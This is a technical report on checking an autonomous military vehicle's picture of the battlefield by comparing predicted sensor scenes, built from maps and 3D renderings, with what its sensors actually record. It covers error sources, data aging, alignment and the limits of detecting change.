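# Comparing anticipated and observed scenes to detect errors in an autonomous system's picture of the battlefield

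## What the check compares and which errors it looks for

An autonomous military vehicle acts on its picture of the battlefield, an internal account of where it is, what is around it and what state those things are in. Part of the picture comes from sensors during the mission, but much of it comes from pre-mission data, the maps, elevation models, imagery and intelligence reports that planners load before departure. A computer can use the same data to predict what the vehicle's cameras and radars should record at each point of the route. If what they record differs from the prediction by more than chance would explain, the picture may be wrong, and the vehicle or its operator has reason not to rely on it.

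The method has no settled name. Engineers have worked on parts of it under the names terrain matching (finding a position by comparing the ground below with a stored map), change detection (finding what differs between two images of the same place), integrity monitoring (warning when a navigation error may have grown too large) and runtime assurance (supervising a complex system with a simpler one while it operates). Nobody seems to have published an account of a fielded system that checks a whole battlefield picture this way. The need for one is easier to document. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) lists undetected failures in real-world use among the risks of AI-enabled lethal autonomous weapons, and attributes them to gaps in validation and too much trust in the software's output.

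### The loop

For example, an uncrewed reconnaissance aircraft might follow a river valley where its pre-mission data show a bridge over the river, a road leading to it, and an empty field beside the road. As the aircraft flies, its computer repeats five steps: predict, observe, align, measure the difference, and decide.

The computer starts from the aircraft's estimated position, altitude and heading, and predicts what a given sensor should record at that place and time if the picture is right. This prediction is called the anticipated scene. For example, it may contain a dark band of river, a pale line of road, a bridge where they meet, and an empty field. The prediction requires a sensor model, which describes how the sensor turns a scene into measurements, including its errors. A daylight camera records the bridge as a grey strip, but in an infrared image it may be brighter or darker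 than the water, depending on the time of day.

The observed scene is what the sensor records. It can stay as raw pixels, or software can convert the pixels into a label such as "bridge, 2 kilometres ahead". Labels are easier to compare with a map, but the labelling software can introduce errors.

Registration aligns the two scenes so that each place in the world is compared with itself. If the aircraft's heading is off by one degree, an object 2 kilometres away appears about 35 metres to one side of its true position. That is several times the width of an ordinary road bridge, so without alignment the check would compare bridge with water and report a large difference when nothing is wrong. But if the software can shift one scene without limit to fit the other, it can hide the position error that the check is meant to find, so the size of the shift is worth keeping as evidence.

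The residual is the measured difference that remains. It might be a difference in brightness, the distance in metres between the bridge's anticipated and observed positions, or the number of objects that appear in only one scene.

The system issues a warning if the residual is large enough. A false alarm is a warning issued when nothing relevant in the picture is wrong, and a missed detection is an error in the picture that raises no warning. A system may also attach a probability to its warning, and these probabilities should be calibrated, meaning that they match how often the warnings turn out to be right. For example, about 90 of every 100 warnings issued at 90 percent should be right. Some missed detections are caused by a shared error, a fault that affects both the anticipated and the observed scene, so that they agree although both are wrong. A shared error can come from an honest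 mistake in a common source or from deliberate deception.

### Five explanations for a missing bridge

The aircraft rounds a bend, and the observed scene shows only river where the anticipated scene has a bridge. This mismatch has five possible causes.

| Cause | What happened in the valley | What else would probably differ |
|---|---|---|
| The world has changed | Somebody destroyed the bridge after the last satellite image | Little: road and field match, and there may be rubble in the water |
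| The pre-mission data were wrong | An analyst took a weir for a bridge | Little: road and field match, but the weir is there and there is no rubble |
| The aircraft is not where its navigation system puts it | It is over the next valley, or well upstream | Road, field and slopes are out of place too |
| A sensor has failed | Part of the camera's detector has gone dead | The same blank patch appears in every frame, and a second sensor still records the bridge |
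| Software has misread a good image | The bridge is in the image, but the software gave it no label | The raw pixels fit the anticipated scene, though the labels do not |

Telling these errors apart is harder than it looks in the table, because the right-hand column applies only if the aircraft can see everything else. Cloud may hide the road and the field. With a narrow field of view, the image may show only water, and then a destroyed bridge, a bridge that never existed and a navigation error of a few hundred metres all produce the same frame. If engineers cleared the rubble, even a clear view will not distinguish a demolished bridge from a bad map entry. Trucks in the supposedly empty field could mean that a unit has moved in, that the imagery was old, that the aircraft is looking at a different field, that the infrared camera has a few faulty pixels, or that the software has labelled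 hay bales as vehicles.

A destroyed bridge, a bad map entry or a navigation error means the picture was wrong before the camera took its image. After a sensor failure or a misreading, the picture is still right and becomes wrong only if the aircraft overwrites it with the bad observation. A large residual alone doesn't show whether the picture or the observation is wrong. A University of Edinburgh project with the defence company Leonardo studies the sensor side of this problem: how tracking and navigation data might be lost, corrupted or falsified, how to detect this, and how to limit the effects.

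Accident investigators face the same ambiguity. *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (Sparrow, Tate and colleagues, 2018), written at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that advises the US government, discusses the collision in which an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian crossing a road at night. The investigation was still under way, but early reports suggested that the vehicle had detected the pedestrian and taken no evasive action. The software might have mistaken the pedestrian for something harmless, such as a plastic bag, misjudged the pedestrian's position relative to the roadway, or predicted that the pedestrian would be out of the way in time. Or it might have identified the hazard correctly but left the braking to the human driver, because the designers knew that such identifications were so often false. Sparrow and colleagues argue that,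 to choose among these explanations, investigators need the vehicle's world model (the database its perception and decisions draw on, similar to what this report calls a picture) from before, during and after the event. In the valley example, too, operators can better investigate the cause of an alarm if the aircraft stores the raw image, the labels and the anticipated scene along with it.

Their report also distinguishes an incorrect world model from an incomplete one. An incorrect model contradicts the facts, while an incomplete one may be accurate but lack information needed for a good decision. For example, a car can measure the grip of its wheels accurately but brake badly on ice because it has no record of temperature or recent weather. Comparing scenes is suited to finding contradictions, but it can miss omissions. If the system's picture has the bridge in the right place but doesn't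 include how much weight it can bear, the anticipated and observed scenes will match, and the bridge may still collapse under a convoy that relies on the picture.

### Why nobody can list the failures in advance

Most of the explanations for the missing bridge involve bad data, and the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) has published the fullest treatment of bad data in this setting. According to *Known Unknowns* (Holland Michel, 2021), an autonomous system can perform as its designers intend only if the data it gathers are accurate, relevant, complete, and of the same kind as the data engineers used to build and test it. War makes all four requirements hard to meet. *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021) lists the most common faults as incomplete data, low-quality data, incorrect or false data, and differences between development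 and deployment data.

Each of these faults can occur in the valley. Cloud over half the river makes the data incomplete, and vibration lowers their quality by blurring the image. A satellite-navigation receiver that reports the wrong position supplies incorrect data. If the bridge detector was trained on pictures of concrete motorway bridges and the bridge in the valley is timber, there is a discrepancy between development and deployment. These faults can enter a scene comparison through the pre-mission data as well as through the sensors.

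Holland Michel argues that real battlefields vary more than the sample of data on which engineers build and verify a system. The system will therefore meet some situations its testers never tried, and with enough use, it will fail in some of them. These failures are known unknowns because testers can be confident that they will happen but cannot predict which ones will occur or when. When UNIDIR (2021) released the study, Holland Michel called autonomous systems unique among complex weapons because their failure modes are "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable".

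The claim of uniqueness is debatable, since crewed aircraft and ordinary missiles have also failed in undocumented ways. The point about warning is stronger. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields*, an article on the study, compares two errors. Soldiers can watch for a targeting camera mistaking trees for civilians if tests have shown that it sometimes does so. But if an infrared sensor takes the heat of several radiators for a group of people, and no test ever produced that mistake, they have no reason to doubt the system until the shooting is over. A similar confusion occurred in October 2020, when an executive of a military sensor company demonstrated an algorithm meant to distinguish military from civilian vehicles. In the video, the algorithm marked a person walking in a car park and a tree as identical targets.

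The best general argument for comparing scenes is that the check can detect errors even when engineers did not anticipate the cause, such as radiators. If the pre-mission data describe a building as empty and the aircraft reports a dozen people in it, the check will find the disagreement whatever caused it. However, it cannot detect errors that produce no such disagreement, and the data it compares may be faulty in any of the ways UNIDIR describes.

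Spazian and colleagues describe a legal paradox. It may not be possible to hold anyone responsible for harm from a technical fault that nobody could specifically have anticipated, yet the knowledge that all autonomous systems fail may itself be a basis for anticipating harm. A recorded alarm would probably weaken the case against holding anyone responsible, because operators who had been warned that the aircraft's picture didn't match its sensor data could hardly say that nothing pointed to a fault.

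### How much sensor error an aircraft can bear

In *Relating Sensor Degradation to Vehicle Situational Awareness for Autonomous Air Vehicle Certification*, Costello, a US Navy officer, and Xu, an engineer at the University of Maryland, tried to quantify when a vehicle's picture of its surroundings stops being good enough. Pilots speak of situational awareness, which in the standard definition means perceiving what is around, understanding it, and projecting what it will do next. One case that prompted the work was an autonomy demonstration for the US Marine Corps, in which a UH-1 helicopter used satellite positioning, laser ranging and cameras to fly resupply missions with a safety pilot aboard. The pilot compared the helicopter's picture with the world and had to take over at least twice because they did not match. On one flight the helicopter was passing dangerously close to trees, and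 on a later one the pilot intervened to keep it from flying into them. The team then added a delay before the helicopter moved off, to give the processors longer to build their picture, and saw no more trouble with path planning.

Costello and Xu made their measurements in AFSIM, a simulation environment that the US Air Force Research Laboratory manages. An unarmed surveillance aircraft is stationed at 20,000 feet, and a hostile aircraft starts 60 nautical miles away and flies straight toward it at 300 knots. The surveillance aircraft must withdraw when the threat is 20 miles away, though it can return later. At 10 miles it must leave permanently. It may be lost if it waits too long, but leaving too early deprives troops on the ground of support.

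It has a radar and an infrared tracker, and software fuses their measurements into one track. Each sensor has an error in azimuth, in elevation and in range, expressed as a standard deviation. Costello and Xu set each of the six errors to 3, 5 or 7 (degrees for the angles, nautical miles for range) and ran all 729 combinations. For each run they recorded the distance between the fused track and the true position of the threat, at 20 miles and again at 10, and fitted a linear equation to the results. At 20 miles, with rounded coefficients, the predicted error in metres is

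E = −528.3 + 57.4a + 54.1b + 4.7c + 54.6d + 61.4e − 10.2f

where a, b and c are the infrared tracker's errors in azimuth, elevation and range, and d, e and f are the radar's. The fit accounted for about 82 percent of the variation at both distances. Four senior naval officers with experience of such withdrawals then set the limits of tolerable error at 800 metres for the 20-mile decision and 400 metres for the 10-mile one. To leave a margin of 10 percent, Costello and Xu required the predicted error to stay below 727 and 363 metres.

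With all six errors at 5, the equation gives about 582 metres, which passes. The corresponding equation for 10 miles gives about 443 metres, which fails. By this standard, the same aircraft with the same sensors has a good enough picture for the reversible decision but not for the irreversible one. Whether a picture is adequate depends on the decision it is used for, and any threshold for a residual in the valley will also depend on the decision.

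On 25 new combinations of errors, the equations were off by an average of 6 percent at 20 miles and 9 percent at 10 miles. Individual predictions were off by up to 20 and 30 percent respectively, more than the margin allows for, although every miss above 10 percent was an overestimate and therefore on the cautious side. A more serious weakness is that, to make the simulation repeatable, every run applied the same multiple of the standard deviation at a given point in the approach. The equation therefore describes only one pattern of error at different strengths. That may be why its last term is negative, which taken literally means that a less accurate radar range measurement improves the track.

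Later work supports this concern. *Refining autonomous vehicle situational awareness due to varying sensor error* (2024) used a larger set of runs in the same environment, this time with random errors. It still found a statistically significant relationship between sensor error and track error, but the resulting equations could not provide enough awareness for sound decisions. In *Using Sensor Errors to Define Autonomous System Situational Awareness*, Costello, Jaramillo Cienfuegos and Xu (2024) ran each of the 729 settings 2,000 times, for more than 1.4 million simulations, and again derived inequalities that mark where awareness stops being valid. They assumed that all sensor errors were known.

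That information is rarely available in flight. A camera with a failing detector does not report its standard deviation, and only a simulator has the true position of every object. In the valley, the check has to treat the anticipated scene as the truth, including any errors the pre-mission data introduced.

### Two checks that answer other questions

Engineers who want to know when to distrust a learned model (software trained on examples) often use out-of-distribution detection, which tests whether an input resembles the model's training data. The test needs no map or position. Sparrow and colleagues illustrate why it is useful with an image classifier whose training pictures of cats show only house cats and tigers. The classifier will probably do badly with cougars, even though its design and code contain no mistakes.

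A scene comparison measures agreement with a particular place instead, and the two tests can easily give opposite results. An image of a river without its expected bridge resembles thousands of training pictures, so an out-of-distribution detector doesn't flag it, but the scene comparison does. After a snowfall, the detector may flag the image if the model learned from summer pictures, while a comparison based on the shape of the terrain finds the valley, the road embankment and the bridge in place. Running both tests helps with diagnosis, because an unfamiliar image makes a misreading by the software more likely than a missing bridge. *Resolving Confusion of Unknowns in Autonomous Vehicles* makes a related distinction between what is unknown to a learned model, to the vehicle, and to the engineers and analysts behind it. A timber bridge could be absent from the model's training data but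 present on the aircraft's map and familiar to everyone who planned the flight.

Checks on decisions look for another kind of error, the bad choice. Sparrow and colleagues define this as a choice that conflicts with the mission's goals and priorities even though the system's understanding of the world is complete and correct. The aircraft in the valley might locate the bridge, the road and a newly arrived air-defence battery exactly, with a residual close to zero, and still plan a route within the battery's range.

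Testing choices of that kind is getting harder. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, reviewed 240 documented testing practices for systems that pursue goals over many steps, pick their own sources of information and retain memory between runs. They found that these practices don't support broad claims about how such a system will behave as a whole. If the methods mature, they could support narrower claims, such as those about bounded mission envelopes and about constraints that software can enforce while the system runs. The planned envelope of the valley flight is one such limit. It covers the area, time, conditions and actions that commanders approved, and it can keep the aircraft out of the battery's range even when the picture is right but the route is bad.

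## Building the anticipated scene from pre-mission data

An aircraft's computer has to turn maps, elevation data and old photographs into a prediction of what one sensor will observe at a given moment. It selects the relevant data, locates the sensor within it, works out what is visible from there, applies the sensor model, and attaches an uncertainty to the result. Planners can prepare much of this on the ground, for example by rendering views along the planned route. But no aircraft follows its route exactly, so the computer can't make the final prediction until the navigation system provides a position.

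### From stored data to a predicted measurement

The pre-mission data for the valley might include a ten-year-old elevation model, a satellite image from last week, and a report from yesterday that the field was empty. The newest source isn't always the best, and the elevation model may still be accurate because terrain usually changes slowly. Each item should be stored with its date and accuracy, because the uncertainty of the prediction depends on both.

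Stored maps also contain mistakes from the survey. Artan, Castellano-Quero and colleagues (2026), in *Self-supervised quality evaluation of grid maps without ground truth*, describe the usual ones in maps that robots build indoors: doubled or bent walls where the software misaligned two scans, half-missing obstacles where the sensor collected little data, and traces of things that were moving at the time. They trained a neural network to compress and reconstruct small patches of a map, then flagged the cells it reconstructed worst, on the assumption that most of a map is right and that mistakes look unusual. A planner could screen a map this way without a correct map to compare it with. But because they set the cutoff so that about 5 percent of cells in the training map exceed it, the method finds the most suspicious places but doesn't measure how many mistakes there are. It would also miss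 mistakes that look ordinary, such as a normal-looking bridge that doesn't exist.

The next step is to place the sensor. The navigation system reports the position and attitude (roll, pitch and heading) of the airframe, and the camera sits somewhere else on it, usually at an angle. Dinkel, Di and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Agent 3D Map Reconstruction and Change Detection in Microgravity with Free-Flying Robots*, do this for Astrobee, a small robot that floats around the International Space Station. They multiply the pose of the robot's body by the pose of the camera relative to the body, which they measured beforehand. The standard camera equation then gives the pixel where any point in the world should appear:

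x = K R (X − t)

Here X is the position of the point, such as one end of the bridge, and t is the position of the camera. The matrix R rotates the difference between these positions into the camera's axes, and K contains the focal length and the centre of the image. The result x has three components, and dividing the first two by the third gives the column and row of the pixel.

Suppose the camera has a focal length of 2,000 pixels and the bridge is 2 kilometres ahead. A point 100 metres to the right of the camera's axis should appear 2,000 × 100 / 2,000 = 100 pixels to the right of the image centre. At that distance, one metre on the ground covers one pixel, so the 35-metre shift from a one-degree heading error appears as a 35-pixel shift in the image.

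The equation gives a pixel for the bridge even if a hill hides it. To work out what is visible, the computer traces a ray from the camera through each pixel and keeps the first surface the ray meets. Near the crest of a ridge, a few metres of altitude can change whether the bridge is in view, so the prediction there should be "possibly visible".

A radar altimeter, which measures the height of the aircraft above the ground, needs a much simpler prediction:

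r = z − h(x, y)

where z is the aircraft's altitude and h(x, y) is the stored terrain height at the point below it. At an altitude of 1,250 metres over a field with a stored height of 900 metres, the altimeter should read 350 metres. The two heights must start from the same zero. Satellite receivers calculate height above an idealised ellipsoid, while many maps use sea level, and the difference can be tens of metres. Over a forest, the echo may come from the treetops or from the ground, and the elevation model may contain either. The altimeter works in the dark and in haze, but all it can test is the shape of the terrain, and a flat valley floor gives the same reading everywhere.

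For a camera, the sensor model has to add blur, noise, exposure and the effect of the air. In uniform haze, contrast falls exponentially with distance:

C = C₀ e^(−βd), with β ≈ 3.9 / V

where C₀ is the contrast at close range, d the distance, and V the visibility that a weather report would give. If visibility is 10 kilometres, a bridge 2 kilometres away keeps about 46 percent of its contrast with the water. If visibility is 4 kilometres, it keeps 14 percent, and a grey bridge over a grey river may disappear into the camera's noise. The anticipated scene should then contain a bridge too faint to detect, and its absence from the image is no evidence that anybody destroyed it.

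If software labels the image, the prediction also has to include the chance that the software misses the bridge. Williams (2025), in *The SET Perceptual Factors Framework*, proposes a structure for modelling such errors. It traces how conditions in the vehicle, the environment and the target combine into factors such as glare, motion blur and low light. Glare, for example, arises when sunlight enters the camera at a bad angle. A statistical model then converts the state of the camera, the fog and the light into a probability of detection or a spread of likely positions. With a low sun over the river, the prediction might be that the detector has a 70 percent chance of reporting the bridge. Williams provides no measurements, so someone would still have to find out how a particular detector performs on bridges in haze, probably through many test flights or a good simulator.

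### Four levels of prediction

The anticipated scene doesn't have to be an image. It can also be a few landmarks, a list of objects, or a sentence.

| Level | Prediction in the valley | What it can reveal | Harmless changes that upset it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels or range points | The brightness of each pixel, or the distance to the ground along each beam | Almost any visible change, including objects that nobody thought to list | Shadows, seasons, wet ground, waves, and small errors of alignment |
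| Landmarks | The pixel positions of a road junction and the two ends of the bridge | Errors in position and heading, and the loss of a landmark | Snow on the junction, a tree in leaf, or a similar junction nearby |
| Lists of objects | One bridge, one road, no vehicles in the field | Objects that are missing, new or in the wrong place | Ordinary traffic, livestock, and a detector that confuses hay bales with trucks |
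| Statements | "The bridge is intact" | Contradictions that affect the mission | Few changes in the scene, but borderline cases such as repair work or a broken railing |

*Model-Centered Assurance For Autonomous Systems* (Jha, Rushby and Shankar, 2020) gives the main argument for predicting sensor data. Perception has to infer causes from effects, and different worlds can produce the same sensor readings. It is easier to predict the readings that a given world would produce. Prediction also helps to choose between rival explanations. If an object might be a bicycle or a pedestrian, the system can predict a different movement for each, because bicycles tend to go with the traffic and pedestrians across it. Over time, the better explanation should produce smaller prediction errors. An aircraft could similarly predict one scene with a bridge and another with a weir, and see which fits better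 as it approaches.

Jha and colleagues call pixels "too low" a level for prediction, because details such as colour are irrelevant, and find object lists "attractive". Ignoring such details is reasonable for a car on a motorway, but on a battlefield a scorched patch may be the only visible sign that a shell has hit a bridge, and an object list would still contain one bridge. They also acknowledge that getting from an image to an object list may require some of the backward inference they wanted to avoid. They said their proposed architecture needed experimental validation.

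Statements such as "the bridge is intact" are closest to what a commander wants to know, but no sensor measures "intact". The system has to translate the word into things a camera can record, such as an unbroken strip from bank to bank and a continuous shadow on the water. A bridge with a cracked pier might pass both tests. A practical system would probably use several levels at once, checking its position against terrain and landmarks and checking objects for changes.

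### How errors in map, position and sensor combine

Suppose the map gives the position of the bridge to within 1.6 metres, and the navigation system gives the aircraft's sideways position to within 0.8 metres and its heading to within 0.046 degrees, each expressed as a standard deviation. With the same camera 2 kilometres away, these errors amount to 1.6, 0.8 and 1.6 pixels. If they are independent, their squares add, and the prediction error is

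√(1.6² + 0.8² + 1.6²) = 2.4 pixels.

The software that finds the end of the bridge in the observed scene makes errors too. If its measurement error is 1.8 pixels and independent of the prediction error, the expected spread of the difference between the two scenes is

√(2.4² + 1.8²) = 3.0 pixels.

A difference of 4 pixels would then be unremarkable, while a difference of 15 would need an explanation.

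The spread grows as the aircraft approaches. At 500 metres, one metre covers four pixels, so the map and position errors grow to 6.4 and 3.2 pixels while the heading error stays at 1.6. The prediction error is 7.3 pixels, three times as large, although the map and navigation are just as accurate as before. A fixed threshold in pixels would therefore be too loose at long range or too strict up close.

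The rule holds only for independent errors. If the errors of 2.4 and 1.8 pixels always shifted the difference in the same direction, they would add up to 4.2 pixels instead of 3.0. Errors can also cancel. If the aircraft found its position by matching camera images to the same map, and the whole map is 1.6 metres too far east, the position estimate will be too far east as well. The bridge then appears exactly where the computer expects it, so neither error is visible in the image.

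For the altimeter, the errors in altitude, stored height and radar range combine in the same way, and the horizontal position error adds to them in proportion to the slope of the ground. On a hillside that rises one metre for every two metres of horizontal distance, a horizontal error of 10 metres changes the predicted reading by 5 metres, while over the flat field it has no effect.

Dinkel and colleagues allow for this kind of uncertainty by comparing each pixel with the best match in a small region around it. The region is large enough to contain the right pixel 99.7 percent of the time. With a spread of 3.0 pixels in every direction, it is a circle with a radius of about 10 pixels, or 10 metres at the distance of the bridge. A region this large prevents many false differences, but it may also hide a truck that has moved by its own length.

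### How data age

The accuracy of a stored position doesn't decline because the file gets older. What declines is the chance that the world still matches it. For things that shift gradually, such as a riverbank or a snow line, the variance of the stored position can grow with time:

σ²(t) = σ₀² + q t

where σ₀ is the original error and q describes how fast the thing tends to move. For things that stay put until they are suddenly gone, the uncertainty belongs in the probability that they are still there. If an object disappears at a constant rate λ, that probability is

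p(t) = p₀ e^(−λt)

where p₀ is the probability that it was there when the data were new.

The system needs very different rates of disappearance for a bridge and a parked truck. Suppose half of all parked trucks leave within six hours, and a bridge in this sector has a 0.5 percent chance of being destroyed each day. A day after the satellite image, there is about a 6 percent chance that the truck is still there and a 99.5 percent chance that the bridge is. After 30 days, the chance for the bridge is still 86 percent. The system should therefore expect the truck to be gone but treat a missing bridge as unexpected. If it used the truck's rate for both, it would ignore a destroyed bridge, and if it used the bridge's rate, it would raise an alarm for every truck that had driven away.

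Trucks also arrive, so an old sighting should fade toward whatever is normal for the place, which may not be zero:

p(t) = b + (p₀ − b) e^(−kt)

where b is the share of the time that a truck usually stands there and k is the speed at which the old information loses its value. The same equation covers the empty field, with p₀ near zero and the probability rising toward b. It also suits things that alternate, such as the loading bays in a warehouse map that Artan and colleagues tested. Their method flagged the bays because the doors were sometimes open and sometimes closed.

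Constant rates are a simplification. A bridge becomes much more likely to be blown up once an army has retreated across it, and a convoy may leave all at once at dusk. Analysts would need to revise the rates in response to events as well as over time.

### Rendering from a surveyed 3D model

To predict pixels, the computer has to calculate the light as well as the geometry. If surveyors have measured the shape of the valley, a physical renderer can work out how much light each surface receives and reflects. For matt surfaces, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ROS-GS*, use

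C = (ρ / π) (I_sun + I_sky)

where ρ is the share of light that the surface reflects, I_sun is the direct sunlight on it and I_sky is the light from the rest of the sky. The date, time and place determine the direction of the sun. A ray from the surface toward the sun shows whether something blocks the light, in which case the surface is in shadow and I_sun is zero.

Each term in a physical rendering model has a clear meaning, so an analyst can change the time of day or remove a bridge and see how the predicted image changes. However, the inputs are hard to get. Surveys record shapes far more often than materials. An infrared prediction also needs surface temperatures, which depend on the weather over the previous hours, and a radar prediction needs the roughness and moisture of the ground.

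Dinkel and colleagues avoid modeling materials. They project the robot's latest photograph onto a surveyed 3D model and calculate how it would look from the robot's next position. If the model is right, this predicted image should match the next photograph. If somebody has left a bag in the way, its pixels appear in the wrong place in the predicted image. The light barely changes between the two photographs because they come from the same flight, whereas a photograph from last week would give the prediction last week's shadows. They note that methods like this are sensitive to errors in the robot's estimate of its own position.

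### Rendering from learned scenes

Planners can also skip the physics and have software learn the appearance of the valley from survey photographs. A neural radiance field (NeRF) is a neural network that gives the colour and density of any point from any direction. Gaussian splatting, which has largely displaced it where speed matters, represents the scene as a large number of soft, semi-transparent ellipsoids. The colour of a pixel is

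C = Σ cₖ αₖ Tₖ

where cₖ is the colour of the k-th ellipsoid along the line of sight, αₖ its opacity at that pixel, and Tₖ the share of light that the ellipsoids in front of it let through. The software adjusts the ellipsoids until the rendered images match the photographs. Among the methods Liao and colleagues compared, an outdoor NeRF needed more than five minutes for each image, while their own splatting method produced almost 39 images a second. Only the second speed is useful in flight.

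Under good conditions, such renderings can be accurate enough to navigate by. *LSGS-Loc* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimated where a drone had taken a photograph by adjusting the position of a virtual camera until the rendered image matched the photograph. Median position errors on five large outdoor datasets were about 3 to 6 centimetres. Scene comparison is harder when a flight leaves the survey route, arrives in different light, or crosses places with few photographs.

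Most researchers score renderings by peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels. A score of 20 dB corresponds to a typical error of 10 percent of the full brightness range, and 14 dB to 20 percent. In *Extrapolated Urban View Synthesis Benchmark*, Han, Jia and colleagues (2024) trained models on street images from some drives and tested them on those from other drives or other cameras. When the camera moved to another lane, the score of standard Gaussian splatting fell from 21.4 to 16.4 dB. When both position and direction changed, it fell from 21.2 to 15.0 dB, so the typical error roughly doubled, from 9 to 18 percent. Some of this loss may come from real changes between drives. More recent methods still have trouble. *EVolSplat4D* (2026) reports that its fastest variant kept nearby lane markings clear after a sideways shift of 3 metres but rendered the background less well.

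An aircraft can probably tolerate larger shifts than a car, because the effect depends mainly on the change in viewing angle. Moving 3 metres sideways from a wall 10 metres away changes the angle as much as moving 600 metres sideways from a bridge 2 kilometres away. A change of altitude is harder to tolerate. *Sky2Ground* (Wang, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) combined satellite, aerial and ground views of 51 sites, which resembles the mixture a military planner might have. With synthetic images from Google Earth, three kinds of splatting scored between 11.8 and 15.0 dB. Denser coverage helped, but adding real photographs from online reviews and travel videos lowered the scores in eight of nine comparisons. The splatting may not be the only cause of the low scores, because the software that estimated the camera positions scored zero in a separate test at working out where satellite cameras were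 relative to one another.

A model can also produce convincing images from bad geometry. According to *G3Splat* (2025), models that learn to build splats from a few images, when trained only to match views, produce ellipsoids that don't line up with the real surfaces. Such a model might predict camera images well but get laser ranges wrong.

Thin surveys make this worse. *Seeing the Unseen* (2026) reports that splatting deteriorates with very few views, because many different shapes fit the same photographs. *VDGS* (2026) identifies uneven coverage as a weakness in large aerial scenes, where a survey may have photographed one bank of a river from every side and the other only once. Zhang and colleagues found blurred patches and "floaters", blobs hanging in empty air, so their software favours sharp, detailed parts of the rendered image when it estimates a position. In the valley, this would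 help avoid rendering errors, but it could also neglect the river, which has little detail when calm, even in a perfect rendering, and might have a new pontoon bridge on it.

Light is a separate problem, because a splat keeps the illumination of the day of the survey. Shimomura, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *PAM-ToD*, treat the colour of a surface as its reflectance times the light L that falls on it, plus any light E that it emits. If the reflectance stays the same between the survey at time s and the mission at time t, it cancels out:

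c(t) = c(s) · L(t)/L(s) + E(t) − E(s) · L(t)/L(s)

A road with a brightness of 0.6 at noon should have a brightness of 0.06 at dusk if the light is a tenth as strong. If a street lamp adds 0.2, the result is 0.26. One method learns these corrections from a few images taken at the new time and applies them to similar surfaces that those images don't show. It outscored the methods it was compared with, though the tests took place in a driving simulator. An aircraft could collect the images on its way into the valley. But if one of them shows a blackened bridge, the software may learn that bridges are dark this evening and darken the anticipated bridge to match, which would hide the damage. Snow or rain would also break the assumption that reflectance stays the same.

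Other methods don't need images from the same evening. Liao and colleagues separate sun, sky and surface colour so that a user can set the lighting directly. Their method scored 21.9 to 25.3 dB on three real sites under new light, or typical errors of 5 to 8 percent, but it was given the lighting and assumed that surfaces were mostly matt. A sunlit river isn't matt, and it is hard to leave out of the scene. *GaRe* (2025) also separates out the sunlight, and stores ray-traced shadows in the splat so that it can render them in real time. *MS-GS* (2025) uses drone photographs from sunny, snowy, cloudy and dark conditions, and picks the appearance that fits the timestamp of the new image.

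All these methods depend on telling a dark surface from a shaded one, which isn't always possible from photographs. *Zero-Shot UAV Navigation in Forests via Relightable 3D Gaussian Splatting* (2026) describes how software can mistake dark textures for shadows or store a shadow as part of the surface colour. In the valley, the shadow of a cliff might become a permanent dark strip across the field, and the system would report a difference every time the sun moved.

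Renderings fail in patches, so a single error figure for the whole image isn't enough. Gottwald (2025), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Novel Views in Gaussian Splatting*, records how badly each part of the splat reproduced the survey photographs and how well the photographs covered that part, and uses both to estimate the error in new views. Galappaththige, Gottwald and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Photometric Uncertainty in Gaussian Splatting for Novel View Synthesis*, give each ellipsoid an uncertainty value and render that value the same way as colour. A splat built from only a few survey photographs can reproduce them almost perfectly and still have the wrong shape, so the method pushes the uncertainty toward its maximum for directions that no photograph covered.

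On a standard set of densely photographed scenes, their estimates had a correlation with the actual errors of 0.37 for brightness and 0.55 for structure. This was far better than the methods they compared it with, but it still leaves many errors unpredicted. They then used the estimates to give less weight to differences in unreliable parts of the rendering. In a test of change detection, this raised the F1 score, which balances missed changes against false ones and has a maximum of 1, from 0.402 to 0.502 for the simplest detector and from 0.638 to 0.651 for the best. However, it also gives less weight to a real change in a poorly surveyed corner of the valley. The estimate is also a single score per pixel rather than a probability distribution, so engineers can't add it to the 2.4 and 1.8 pixels until they have tested how large the errors are at each score.

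## Measuring the difference between the two scenes

The computer has to align the anticipated scene with the observed scene, then measure the remaining mismatch as a number. The alignment needs as much care as the measurement, because an alignment that corrects a navigation error can also hide a real change.

### How alignment can hide a change

Suppose engineers have removed the bridge in the valley and built a new one 40 metres downstream. Through the same camera, 2 kilometres away, the new bridge appears 40 pixels to the right of the anticipated one. If the image shows only a bridge and water, the registration software can shift the anticipated scene 40 pixels to the right and reduce the residual to zero. The aircraft may also change its heading estimate by 1.1 degrees, because a heading error of that size would have produced the same image. Its picture then has the wrong position for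 the bridge and the wrong heading for the aircraft.

More landmarks make this mistake less likely. Suppose the image also shows a road junction, a barn and a field corner at about the same distance, none of which has moved, and the aircraft is 5 metres to one side of its estimated position. These three landmarks appear 5 pixels to the right of their predicted positions, and the bridge appears 45 pixels to the right. A least-squares alignment, which minimises the sum of the squared differences, shifts the predicted scene by the average, 15 pixels. The bridge then appears 30 pixels out of place instead of 40, and the other three landmarks appear 10 pixels out of place. Shifting by the median, 5 pixels, correctly matches the three landmarks and shows the bridge 40 pixels from its old position.

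Random sample consensus, a common method for finding the camera's position, calculates a position from a few randomly chosen points and counts how many other points agree with it. It repeats this many times and keeps the position that the most points agree with. *Learning from Automatic 3D Gaussian Splatting Edits for Online Bayesian Scene Change* (2026) uses this method to align new photographs with a stored 3D model. Such methods can fail when most of the landmarks have changed, for example after a flood or heavy shelling, or when most of the usable points lie on one object that has moved.

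Cars that navigate by stored maps have the same problem when road crews repaint the lanes. In *RTMap*, Du, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a network to separate the map elements that the cameras confirm from outdated ones, then estimated the car's position from only the confirmed elements. Compared with using every stored element, this cut the average sideways error from 0.163 to 0.125 metres. The error along the road fell by a smaller proportion, from 0.686 to 0.633 metres. Detecting changes and locating the vehicle are therefore partly the same problem, and solving them together can improve both.

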